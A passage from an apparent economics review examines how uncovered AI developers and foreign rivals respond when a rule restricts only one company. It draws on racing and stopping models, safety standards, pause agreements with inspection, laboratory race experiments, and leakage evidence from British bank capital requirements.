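Birch paces beside an unregulated Alder because racing would provoke Alder to race too. Once the rule prevents Alder from retaliating, Birch does better by racing ahead. A one-sided rule could therefore end a truce that the two companies would otherwise have kept. If they were already racing, however, Birch was at full speed before the rule and can't accelerate. And if the hazard is above 1, Birch prefers to pace even though Alder can't retaliate. At a hazard of 1.2, for example, racing past a restricted Alder gives Birch only 0.370.

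A similar problem arises when companies hide their best systems. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new system becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed delay. A company that secretly starts racing can then build up a lead before its rival responds, so pacing becomes harder to sustain as the delay grows. With the numbers above, both companies keep pacing only if the delay is below about 0.61, where one unit of time is how long a racing company takes to gain one unit of capability. For Birch, a permanent limit on Alder is like an infinite delay, because Alder never responds.

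This suggests that a government hoping to preserve mutual restraint might exempt Alder from the limit whenever a rival exceeds it. The exemption would restore the threat, but it would also give Alder's managers a reason to welcome a rival exceeding the limit.

### How a follower responds to the first company that stops

*Racing to Ruin*, by the same two economists, replaces the choice of speed with a choice of when to stop. Each company advances at full speed until it stops, and it cannot start again. Only advancing the frontier is dangerous, so once both companies have stopped, the danger ends and both keep earning profits from what they have built.

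Suppose Alder stops at some level of capability. Birch continues as long as the proportional rise in its profit from a little more capability exceeds the hazard. If Alder stops early, Birch continues alone for a while. The ceiling is the level at which two equally capable companies would gain too little from continuing to justify the hazard. If Alder stops at or beyond the ceiling, Birch stops immediately. If each company can immediately see the other stop, neither goes past the ceiling, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will too.

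The follower's stopping point also depends on how far its rival got. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a stronger rival raises the proportional gain from a company's own progress, or at least doesn't lower it. In one of its examples, the companies divide a market according to the difference in their capabilities. A company far ahead already has most of the customers, so it gains little by going further. The table uses that example's parameters and supposes that a rule stops Alder at a chosen level.

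| Alder stops at | Birch stops at | Probability of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2.75 (no rule) | 2.75 | 63% |
| 2 | 2.35 | 54% |
| 1 | 1.80 | 41% |
| 0 | 1.23 | 27% |

Birch always goes further than a restricted Alder, but not as far as it would have gone without the rule. When the rule stops Alder at 1, Alder's final capability falls by 1.75 units and Birch's falls by 0.95, so leakage in final capability is about minus 54 percent. Applying the same limit to both developers would lower the probability of a catastrophe to 22 percent, and the one-sided rule achieves a little over half of that reduction. Birch develops at the same speed as it would have without the rule but stops sooner, so a measurement of its speed soon after the rule took effect would show no change.

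The paper is about companies that choose to stop, so applying it to a legal restriction is an inference. The follower's reasoning depends only on where Alder stopped and whether it will stay there, not on why it stopped. If Alder's strength did not affect the proportional rate at which Birch's profit grew, as in another of the paper's examples, Birch would stop at the ceiling whatever the rule did to Alder. If Birch's profit grew proportionally faster with its own progress when Alder was weaker, which the paper rules out, Birch might go beyond the ceiling.

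A legal restriction could also help when companies learn of each other's decisions only after a delay, because a company that voluntarily stops first may wait a long time for its rival to notice. The August 2026 revision of *Racing to Ruin* also finds that if news is slow enough, there are equilibria in which both companies race forever and a catastrophe is certain. In the July version's numerical example, such equilibria exist if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. When news is fast, the companies stop soon after reaching the ceiling, but each still prefers the other to stop first.

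Companies may also doubt that their rivals would ever stop. With the same numbers, a company gets 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does, 1.18 if both race forever, and 10 if both stop. Because a joint stop is worth so much, a company that expects its rival to learn of its stop instantly will stop first if it sees more than about a 5% chance that the rival is rational. Below that probability, it won't stop first even with perfect monitoring.

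A public, permanent and well-enforced halt on Alder would remove the delay and the doubt for Birch, who would know exactly where Alder had stopped. A temporary pause would be much less convincing. *Racing to Ruin* assumes every stop is irreversible, so it does not show what Birch would do if it expected Alder to resume in a year.

### A credible promise to go slower

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a company's chance of being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), but leaves less for safety. AGI means systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of mental tasks.

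According to the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), the results imply that a company that convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace should lead its competitors to slow down too. All the companies can end up better off, including the one that made the promise. This is more optimistic than Gan's result, in which rivals slow down only if the prize is large enough.

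The promise has to be credible because a company that could quietly return to its old pace would be tempted to do so. A law that binds only Alder could provide that credibility, although this is an inference from results about commitments. Competitors respond to what Alder will do, largely regardless of whether Alder agreed to it. The law would most resemble the promise if it moved Alder's resources from speed to safety. A cap that left some of Alder's computing power unused would slow Alder without adding safety work, so the results on commitments apply less well to it.

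Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the number of companies passes a critical level, they may go on racing even when reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris account that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well compete and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning with a model in which the shared loss cancels out of the conditions that determine each side's choice, so the fear of coming second dominates and both race.

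A rule on Alder could weaken this fatalism. If Birch thinks Alder will probably cause a catastrophe anyway, its own restraint seems pointless. But if Alder were under a strict cap and Birch had no other serious competitor, Birch would be the main remaining source of danger and could prevent a catastrophe by slowing down. If several other companies stayed outside the rule, however, each could still assume that the others would not slow down.

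Driving Alder out of the industry might therefore have a larger effect. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, having fewer companies shifts resources from speed to safety. Gan finds that two laboratories would each devote 11 percent of their computing power to research, compared with 50 percent each for three. Much of that difference, however, comes from assuming that the total hazard at a given research share is the same for two laboratories as for three, so each of the two accounts for half of it instead of a third. If the hazard from each laboratory stays the same instead, Gan's formula puts the two rivals at roughly 35 percent whether Alder is banned or held to 0.06 percent.

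### If the rival doubts the danger

In all these models, the companies agree about how dangerous their work is. If Birch thinks the risk is small, it has much less reason to slow down, whatever happens to Alder. Gan's calculations suggest that at a catastrophe probability of 5 percent, a month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by only 0.31 percent at the usual racing speed. With three laboratories, discounting alone would justify going faster unless a month of delay lowered the hazard by at least 0.75 percent. Because 0.31 percent is below that threshold, Birch would devote more than half of its computing power to research even with no prize for arriving early, and restricting Alder wouldn't change that.

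Surveys that Gan cites put the median estimate among AI researchers at 5 to 10 percent. He argues that his model should use a higher number because it assumes that a very rapid takeoff is already under way. But Birch's response depends on the number its own managers believe, and a regulator in Alder's country may have little influence over that.

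## How the form and reach of a rule change the response

A regulator chooses what its rule limits and whom the rule covers, and both choices affect what Birch could gain by going faster, even if the regulator can't change how dangerous Birch's managers think AI is. For example, a limit on Alder's speed improves Birch's chance of finishing first, while a requirement to do more safety work may hardly change it.

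### Safety standards that leave speed free

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies a safety standard to all three of its laboratories. Each must put a set share of its computing power into safety research, but can divide the rest between capability research and customers as it likes.

| Required safety share | Research share each laboratory chooses | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if a common rule also set the pace |
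|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The standard lowers the risk, but the laboratories respond by speeding up, because better safety knowledge makes each month of haste less dangerous while a head start is worth as much as before. If the laboratories had kept research at 50 percent under the strictest standard, the paper's formulas would give a risk of about 46 percent. Their extra speed therefore cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk.

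At a safety share of 25 percent, the laboratories put everything else into research and nothing into serving customers. They can do this only because the model leaves out revenue from customers during the race. A company that depends on that revenue would probably speed up less.

If the 25 percent standard applied only to Alder, its rivals would barely react. A lower risk from Alder doesn't by itself change Birch's best speed. Even if Alder put all its remaining computing power into research, it would finish only about two months sooner. Each rival's chance of winning would then fall from 33 to 31 percent, and its gain from a head start would stay almost the same. A standard may also delay Alder, for instance by requiring long tests before each release, and to that extent it works like a cap.

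### A standard on one company in a supply chain

An uncovered company may also supply the covered one. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, say for hospitals. The developer raises the product to an initial level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it further. In the paper's worked example, each company's cost is the square of the safety improvement it makes, and the product's revenue equals its final level of safety.

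Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally. With no rule, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. The table shows what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for the finished product and holds only the specialist responsible.

| Standard on the specialist | Developer's contribution | Specialist's contribution | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
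| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

A safety standard of 0.49 leads the developer to stop doing safety work, even though the product was already safer than that, because the specialist now has to reach 0.49 whatever the developer does. The developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, while the specialist's falls almost to zero.

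In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. The paper proves that in its basic model, some standard below the unregulated safety level always has this effect, provided each company gets part of the revenue. A standard of 0.5 or more can't backfire this way, because a product that meets it is at least as safe as before. But the specialist still bears most of the cost, and under a strict enough standard the companies would abandon the product.

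The regulator can instead cover both companies. Requiring 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product doubles safety and raises each company's profit to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to do more for safety, but neither could trust the other to keep a promise to do so, and the two standards solve that problem. Because the companies are partners, the result isn't evidence about how a competitor would respond, though it is relevant to laws that regulate uses of AI but exempt the developers of the underlying models.

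### Pacing rules and a foreign follower

Other proposals would limit speed directly. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, summarises four options that the AI Futures Project put forward in August 2026 for slowing American developers:

- A *pause* stops capability research for a time and gives all computing power to customers.
- *Compute floors* reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research. The project's example shares are 70 and 25 percent, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research.
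- A *research lag* requires developers to use older models, for example from nine months earlier, when AI helps with their research.
- A *risk ceiling* limits the chance of catastrophe that each company may cause in a month, for example to 1 percent, with outside assessors estimating the risk.

Gan adds two variants. A *pause with safety* moves the freed computing power into safety research, and a *safety floor* shifts computing power from customers to safety research without slowing capability research.

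*Agreements Have a Clock* applies these rules to the leading country while a foreign follower keeps racing and, as before, learns from the leader. The table gives the probability that either country causes a catastrophe. The last column shows the leader's catch-up time when it is most exposed.

| Rule on the leader | Probability of catastrophe | Part caused by the follower | Probability if the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes | Shortest catch-up time |
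|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13% | 99% | 9.9 months |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% | 1.5 months |
| Research lag | 87% | 36% | 97% | 3.9 months |
| 12-month pause | 71% | 18% | 96% | None |
| Safety floor of 25% | 57% | 16% | 99% | 9.9 months |
| Compute floors | 41% | 31% | 86% | 4.5 months |
| 12-month pause with safety | 29% | 10% | 94% | None |

If the leader had no rivals, the risk ceiling would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the research lag would lower it to 68 percent. With a follower in the race, both rules raise the probability, because they slow the leader near the end and let the follower catch up just when both countries' systems are most dangerous. A risk ceiling has little effect while systems are weak, so the leader hurries through the early stages and slows down later. A research lag also holds the leader back most in the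 late stages, when models are improving fastest and an older model is furthest behind.

Compute floors spread the delay over the whole period, so more of it comes while systems are still fairly weak. They also fund five times as much safety research as the leader did before. Both parts of the rule contribute. The probability is 57 percent with only a safety floor, which does not change research speed, and also 57 percent with the best constant limit on research and no extra safety work. With compute floors, which combine the two, it is 41 percent.

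The case against ceilings and lags depends on when the danger ends. The main calculation assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries, perhaps by using its AI for defence. Any delay to the leader then gives the follower more time to cause a catastrophe. If the danger from the follower continues until the follower finishes, the ceiling and the lag no longer raise the total risk, but they barely lower it. The compute floors still help, but much less.

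Gan also compares the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, readjusting each rule for each set and counting only the danger the leader itself creates. Compute floors lower the probability of catastrophe in all ten cases, by between 15 and 71 percentage points. The effect of a risk ceiling ranges from raising it by 24 points to lowering it by 74. Ceilings do well if safety research becomes much more productive as models improve, because delays that come late then produce the most knowledge.

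The rules also differ in how well a rival can predict the leader's delay. Compute floors fix how the leader uses its computing power, so the delay doesn't depend on how well safety research works. Under a risk ceiling, which fixes the level of danger instead, it does. Gan estimates that a ceiling set to delay the leader by a year would delay it by 25 months if safety research were half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. A foreign developer deciding whether to build a data centre would therefore have to guess how long a ceiling would delay the leader.

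In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower never changes its plans, so the higher risk under a ceiling comes from timing alone. If the follower also invested more when the leader slowed down, rules that let it catch up quickly would look worse.

### Covering a few influential developers

A regulator that can't cover every developer might choose the ones that others watch. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulate this in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. Each developer competes with the neighbours it is linked to, and either always takes safety precautions or never does. Skipping precautions is cheaper and faster, but it can lead to a disaster that wipes out the developer's winnings. Each developer occasionally compares its total winnings with a neighbour's and tends to copy the neighbour if the neighbour has earned more.

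In some of the simulated networks, a few developers have many links and the rest have only a few. Cimpeanu and colleagues make some developers permanently safe, beginning with the best connected. In a short race where caution is better for everyone but doesn't spread by itself, converting the best-connected developers leads many others to act safely too, while converting less connected ones adds little. In a long race, converting only the best-connected developer out of a thousand is usually enough to make everyone safe. This happens even when the group would benefit from taking more risks, so the method can also suppress useful innovation.

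The result depends on developers copying each other. A well-connected developer takes part in many races, so its total winnings are large and its neighbours imitate it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's winnings by its number of links, these networks behave almost like networks where every developer has the same number. A real company might copy a prosperous competitor's safety practices, but it might also see that the competitor prospers for other reasons. In the earlier models, Birch doesn't imitate Alder and may speed up when Alder is limited.

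Nearly all of the few companies at the frontier also compete with one another, so none has many more links than the rest. The simulation seems more relevant to the many smaller companies that might copy the practices of a few large ones.

### A common rule within one country

A common rule removes the chance to overtake a restricted domestic rival. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a common limit achieves far more than the same limit on one laboratory, but it would have to be enforced because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again.

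A common limit on a country's own laboratories may still be a partial rule internationally. The laboratories' preferred limit of 0.06 percent of computing power for research would let the foreign follower overtake them after about 13.6 months. If the government allows at most a year of delay, the best common limit is 7.7 percent, and the probability that its own laboratories cause a catastrophe is 47 percent, compared with 6 percent at the stricter limit. So an uncovered rival abroad can weaken the rule at home even if that rival never changes its plans.

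### Limiting diffusion to the uncovered developer

The government could also try to slow the follower, which would let the leader pause for longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates a 29 percent probability of catastrophe with a safety pause. This falls to 18 percent if better secrecy halves the rate of diffusion and the leader uses the extra time, and to 24 percent if the follower's own research is slowed by a quarter, for instance by restricting its hardware. These estimates leave out what the restrictions would cost and whether they would work.

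They also leave out the follower's response, which the earlier differential game can illustrate. Suppose Birch closes a fifth of its gap with Alder each year by copying, and new security measures reduce this to a tenth of the gap. Birch then has more reason to do its own research, because copying the same advances would take longer. If Alder stays at 10, Birch's investment rises from 0.71 to 0.83, but its long-run capability falls from 4.5 to 3.7.

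Secrecy also gives domestic laboratories a reason to race one another. They would have no reason to race if they published every discovery, but foreign developers could then read the publications too. To avoid both problems, a government would have to find a way for its own companies to share research with one another but not with the rest of the world.

### An agreement that both countries can check

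Another option is to bring the uncovered developer under the rule. *Agreements Have a Clock* analyses an agreement in which two countries stop capability research but continue safety research. A 12-month joint pause is only slightly safer than a 12-month pause by the leader alone, with a 27 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 29 percent. But the leader can't pause alone for much longer without being overtaken, whereas a 24-month joint pause lowers the probability to 7 percent. As with the one-sided rules, the benefit is much smaller if the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes, in which case the probability after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent.

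Each country still has an incentive to cheat. In the paper's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other never responds, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. These payoffs combine the chance of survival, the value of controlling advanced AI and the cost of development. They are illustrative and don't come from data on real governments.

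Inspectors detect cheating at a rate of m findings per month, but a finding helps only if the other country still has time to respond. If this *response window* lasts w months, a cheater escapes with probability e^(−mw). If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other country restarts its programme and both race. The threat to restart is credible because racing is worth 1.0 to the other country and waiting is worth only 0.6.

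Write C for a country's payoff when both pause, D for its payoff from cheating successfully and R for its payoff when both race. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

m ≥ ln[(D − R)/(C − R)]/w.

With the example's numbers, the logarithm in this deterrence condition is 0.383, so a response window of 12 months requires about 0.032 findings per month. A cheater would then face only a 32 percent chance of detection in time, but that is enough to make cheating unattractive, because cheating yields only 0.7 more than complying if it succeeds and 1.5 less if it fails. A government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

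The second condition concerns participation. If each country pays η for each unit of m, it joins only if the agreement is worth at least as much as racing after that cost:

m ≤ (C − R)/η.

With η set at 27, neither country will pay for more than about 0.056 findings per month. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.9 months. Even then, the agreement is not certain, because both countries will race if each expects the other to.

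The response window, which the table measures by the follower's catch-up time, shrinks during the pause. Neither country's systems improve, but both countries keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats after two years has the same capability as when the pause began but 16 times as much computing power, which makes its own research four times as fast. It can therefore close the same visible gap much sooner.

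| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Payoff from the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The payoff from racing is 1.0, so the countries can sustain the agreement until month 18.9. After that, they could still deter cheating, but neither would find it worthwhile. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's "Plan A" proposes a five-year pause between the United States and China.

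Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after a finding, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research extends the agreement to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both sides. The countries could also limit purchases of new chips, since growing computing power shortens the window.

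A closer rival makes agreement harder. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and relied entirely on its own research, it could erase a six-month lead in 4.4 months. At the example's monitoring cost, the two countries couldn't start an agreement.

The dates depend on some debatable assumptions. One assumption in the game is that being overtaken during the pause is a serious loss. In the same simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and reaches the final milestone first. If only finishing first mattered, this follower would have little reason to cheat.

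The example also uses lower risks of catastrophe than the paper's simulations, in which a race from the start has an 80 percent chance of ending in disaster. At that risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible at first. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, when racing is less dangerous, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

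## Laboratory experiments on races and handicapped rivals

In the models, Birch's response to a cap depends on how far behind it is and on whether Alder can react. In a laboratory, researchers can put people in these positions, pay them according to the outcome and see whether they behave as the models predict.

### A race between safe and unsafe development

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the experiment closest to AI development, published in July as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the study. Each participant played a company in a technological race against one other person.

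In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also pays more immediately, earning 2.4 units rather than 1 against a rival who chooses Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 against one who chooses Unsafe. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from then on each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players get 50 each.

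A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 90 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds has a 30 percent chance of a setback. One player's setback never hurts the other, so the experiment doesn't test the models of shared catastrophe.

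Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that their choices in a separate gambling task would predict how they raced. The data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and 64 percent of the time in a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent. But South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10-percent-risk group and only 23 percent of the 60-percent-risk group, and the difference in behaviour is not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other personal characteristics.

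The findings about rivals and race position are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after the main predictions had failed. In the clearest finding, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, enough to raise a 46 percent chance to 67 percent. Part of this difference may reflect pairs that settled into a shared habit. Among players who had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds were 90 percent higher after a rival's Unsafe move in the main regression, but 33 percent higher in an analysis that gave each pair its own baseline. The 33 percent increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

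The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step behind. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. The estimates reverse for players who had just chosen Unsafe, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. A player's position also depends on earlier choices, since the only way to get ahead is to choose Unsafe more often than the rival. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their estimates are associations and don't isolate cause and effect.

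### If the leader could only play Safe

No rule restricted any player in this experiment, but its payoffs show what Birch would gain if a rule forced Alder to choose Safe every time. The table gives Birch's average earnings in a race that lasts nine rounds, the expected length.

| Birch's Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
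| 1 | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| 5 | 110 | 77 | 58 |
| 9 | 109 | 49 | 12 |

At the two higher levels of risk, Birch would maximise its average earnings against a restricted Alder by choosing Unsafe once, which puts it half a step ahead of a rival that cannot catch up. It would then cover 9.5 steps. Participants, whose rivals were free to speed up, chose Unsafe about five times in nine, and a typical participant covered 11.5 steps.

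People who copy their rivals would also slow down. Fernández Domingos and Han simulate two copying strategies, one that starts with Safe and one that starts with Unsafe. If Alder always played Safe, the first strategy would never choose Unsafe, and the second would choose it only in the first round.

Real players might not respond this way. Some participants may have answered Safe with Safe because they expected the rival to retaliate otherwise, and a restricted Alder can't retaliate. Participants also behaved the same at 60 and 90 percent, although the table shows that frequent Unsafe choices cost much more at 90, so they may not have calculated their payoffs closely. Finally, the prize depends only on who is ahead, whereas a company that earns more from better systems, whatever its rival does, would have a reason to keep improving them.

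### Effort by position in patent races

Patent-race experiments measure effort more directly, because players buy progress without also choosing how much danger to accept. *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the Harris and Vickers model, in which leaders invest more than followers and both invest more as the gap closes. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. Investment mostly didn't vary with the gap as predicted, and the race didn't approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more near the finish, but investment rose with progress in general, for reasons the theory doesn't explain.

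In *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, a small change in the parameters can decide whether competition continues or one company becomes an entrenched leader and total research falls. Participants in their experiment responded much less to such changes, and in most versions one player became entrenched as leader. Investment was highest when the rivals were close. A mild cap on Alder might therefore fail to revive competition once one company had an entrenched lead, even where the theory predicts that it would.

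Kassab and Xie ran 470 races with 94 participants in Montreal. The first player to reach 16 points wins a prize of 20 units, worth five Canadian dollars. In each round, a player can buy no points, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8 units. If both players invest, each also gains a free point as a spillover. In equilibrium, players who are level both buy two points a round. A player who is two or more points behind quits, and the leader then buys one point a round. The table shows the average number of points participants actually bought, by their position at the start of the round.

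| Position | Races starting far from the finish | Races starting near the finish |
|---|---|---|
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |

The order is as predicted, but followers kept investing more than the theory suggests. Some were only one point behind, and in equilibrium such players sometimes invest. Still, the theory predicts that followers who start two points behind will quit at once. Few of those who started behind won anything, since about 95 percent of starting leaders won or shared the prize.

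Followers invested less in the second half of a session than in the first. In sessions that began with the long races, their average investment fell from 1.10 points to 0.95. In sessions that began with the short races, it fell from 0.97 to 0.59. The length of the races also changed between halves, but investment fell in both orders, which suggests that followers became more discouraged with practice.

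These results support the idea that a cap can lead a trailing developer to invest more if it lets that developer catch up. Participants invested about twice as much when they were level as when they were behind. The theoretical increase is larger, from zero to two points a round. The comparison is mostly between the same people in different positions, but they reached many of those positions through their own choices, so it doesn't measure the effect of a cap exactly.

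Kassab and Xie, by contrast, set the starting positions themselves, which shows what could happen if a rule took away Alder's lead and then left it free to compete. In equilibrium, a leader with a two-point head start faces no competition and takes 14 rounds to finish a long race. If both players start from zero, the race takes six. In the experiment, players who started level also wasted more of the prize on competing research, as the theory predicts. A single setback for the leader can thus make the whole race faster. A lasting cap is different because it would keep Alder slow even after Birch drew level, and none of these patent-race experiments restricts a leader in that way.

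Kassab and Xie also describe a 2018 experiment by Aghion and co-authors on step-by-step innovation, in which stronger competition in the product market made level rivals invest more and laggards invest less. The same cap could therefore have opposite effects on Birch at different times. If competition were fierce, Birch would have little reason to invest while it was well behind, but a strong reason once the cap had brought it level.

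### Spillovers in the laboratory

In Kassab and Xie's races, players invested more after a round in which they had received a spillover. Because both players must invest for either to receive one, a complete halt by Alder would remove this encouragement. However, habit may explain part of the effect, since the players who received a spillover were already investing.

Another experiment, by Halbheer and co-authors, found that spillovers reduced investment. Participants played companies that had unequal costs and could invest to lower them. Both findings can be right, because companies may invest less if their rivals will share the benefit, yet invest more after receiving a free gain, particularly if they must stay active to receive the next one. A cap on Alder reduces the knowledge that reaches Birch, but Birch's knowledge can still reach Alder, so neither experiment shows what Birch would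 do.

Halbheer and co-authors also varied how unequal the companies were at the start. Widening the gap between their costs while keeping the average the same had no effect on total investment, as theory predicted. A one-sided rule differs somewhat from this change because it burdens one company without helping the other by an equal amount.

### Caps and weaker contestants

*Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants* reports an experiment on all-pay auctions in which one contestant is stronger than the other. Without a cap, weaker contestants were discouraged and bid less than stronger ones. Caps on bids, and rules that awarded ties to the weaker contestant, reduced this discouragement and raised the weaker contestants' average bid. Caps could also raise total bids, as Che and Gale had predicted.

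The caps in Che and Gale's theory apply to both contestants. But when ties go to the weaker contestant, it can be sure of winning by bidding the cap, so a common cap works almost like a cap on the stronger one alone. The experiment therefore supports the earlier prediction that capping only Alder would raise Birch's spending, at least in a contest where the highest bidder always wins. It is much weaker evidence about a Tullock contest, where a small lead is worth less.

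Two-player results may not carry over to a crowded industry. *Bid Caps in Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) shows that in theory, with many contestants and prizes, a common cap always lowers total bids if each extra unit of effort costs no more than the last, but can raise them if each extra unit costs more. AI research may well have rising costs of this kind, but experiments with pairs can't show how a dozen companies would respond.

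Very weak contestants sometimes still compete. In *All-pay contests with unordered cost asymmetry*, Riyanto, Yang and Zhu gave participants different cost functions, so that a contestant who was weak overall could still make small bids cheaply. The weakest contestants took part more often than predicted. Similarly, a developer far behind its rivals may keep a modest research programme if it costs little, even with almost no chance of winning.

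### Overspending and small stakes

People in contest experiments often spend more than equilibrium theory predicts. Some may enjoy winning, and others misjudge their chances. Breitmoser and colleagues explain their results with a *quantal response* model, in which players make mistakes but make costly ones less often. *Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants* attributes most departures from equilibrium to *level-k* reasoning, in which players assume their opponents think fewer steps ahead than they do.

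Random errors alone would make followers in Kassab and Xie's races look more persistent than they should be, because a player whose best choice is to invest nothing can only err by investing too much. They would also make level players look less aggressive, since a player whose best choice is the maximum can only err by investing too little. Both effects shrink the measured difference between the two positions. A company that makes fewer such errors could give up more readily when it is far behind and react more sharply when a cap brings it level.

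Participants in the AI-race experiment had little to lose from a mistake. The prize was £2, the same as the fixed payment for taking part, and the session lasted about 20 minutes. A developer deciding whether to build a data centre risks billions of dollars and can hire people to study its rival's position. But a large budget doesn't guarantee a level-headed decision. Managers' careers may depend on staying in the race, and a government may value not being overtaken far more than the commercial prize.

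Firms and states also differ from participants in more than money. Players in these experiments could invest without first persuading a lender, and nobody could cut off their supply of chips. Their rules were clear and stayed the same during a race, whereas Birch would have to guess how long Alder's cap will last and whether Birch will be capped next. The ranking of race positions by effort probably carries over to firms and states better than the amounts of effort do, since several experiments found that people tried hardest when the race was close. Practice is harder to allow for, because Kassab and Xie's participants had ten races in which to learn when to quit, and an AI developer may get only one.

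## What partial regulation did in other industries and arms races

Banks, manufacturers, scientists and governments have all faced rules that restricted some of them but not their rivals. The restricted side wasn't chosen at random, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the rule. The evidence is strongest for British banks, because economists could use ten years of confidential records, and weakest for Soviet biological weapons, because the official records are still secret.

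### British capital rules and foreign branches

A capital requirement makes a bank fund a minimum share of its assets, weighted by risk, with shareholders' money and similar capital. This money usually costs more than deposits or other debt, so a bank that faces a higher requirement may lend less. From 1998 to 2007, British regulators set a separate requirement for each bank they supervised. They changed these requirements, which ranged from 8 to 23 percent, 132 times.

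These rules covered 104 banks, some British-owned and the rest British subsidiaries of foreign banks. They didn't cover the 173 branches through which other foreign banks lent to British businesses. A branch, unlike a subsidiary, is legally part of the foreign bank, so it is regulated by the bank's home country, which typically required 8 percent. Whenever the British authorities tightened a requirement, the branches were in Birch's position.

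Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, first tested whether the rule affected the banks it covered. They found that a rise of one percentage point in a bank's capital requirement lowered its lending growth by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over about a year. They then matched each branch the rule didn't cover with the regulated banks that lent to the same industries, and isolated the changes in those banks' lending that came from capital requirements. Otherwise, a slump in construction, for example, could have reduced lending by both groups and hidden the branches' response to the rule.

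For each 1 percent the regulated banks cut from their lending, the branches increased theirs by about 3 percent. But the average regulated bank lent 15 times as much as the average branch. A 1 percent cut by all the regulated banks comes to about £9.9 billion, and a 3 percent increase by all the branches to about £3.3 billion, so about a third of the cut leaked to the branches. Aiyar and colleagues consider this a lower bound on leakage, because borrowers could also have turned to lenders abroad or sold bonds.

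The regulated banks didn't respond noticeably to changes in each other's capital requirements. Aiyar and colleagues attribute this to the regulated banks' higher costs, since their requirement averaged about 11 percent and the branches' only 8 percent. When a tighter requirement makes a bank lend less, another bank will take on its customers only if it can lend to them profitably.

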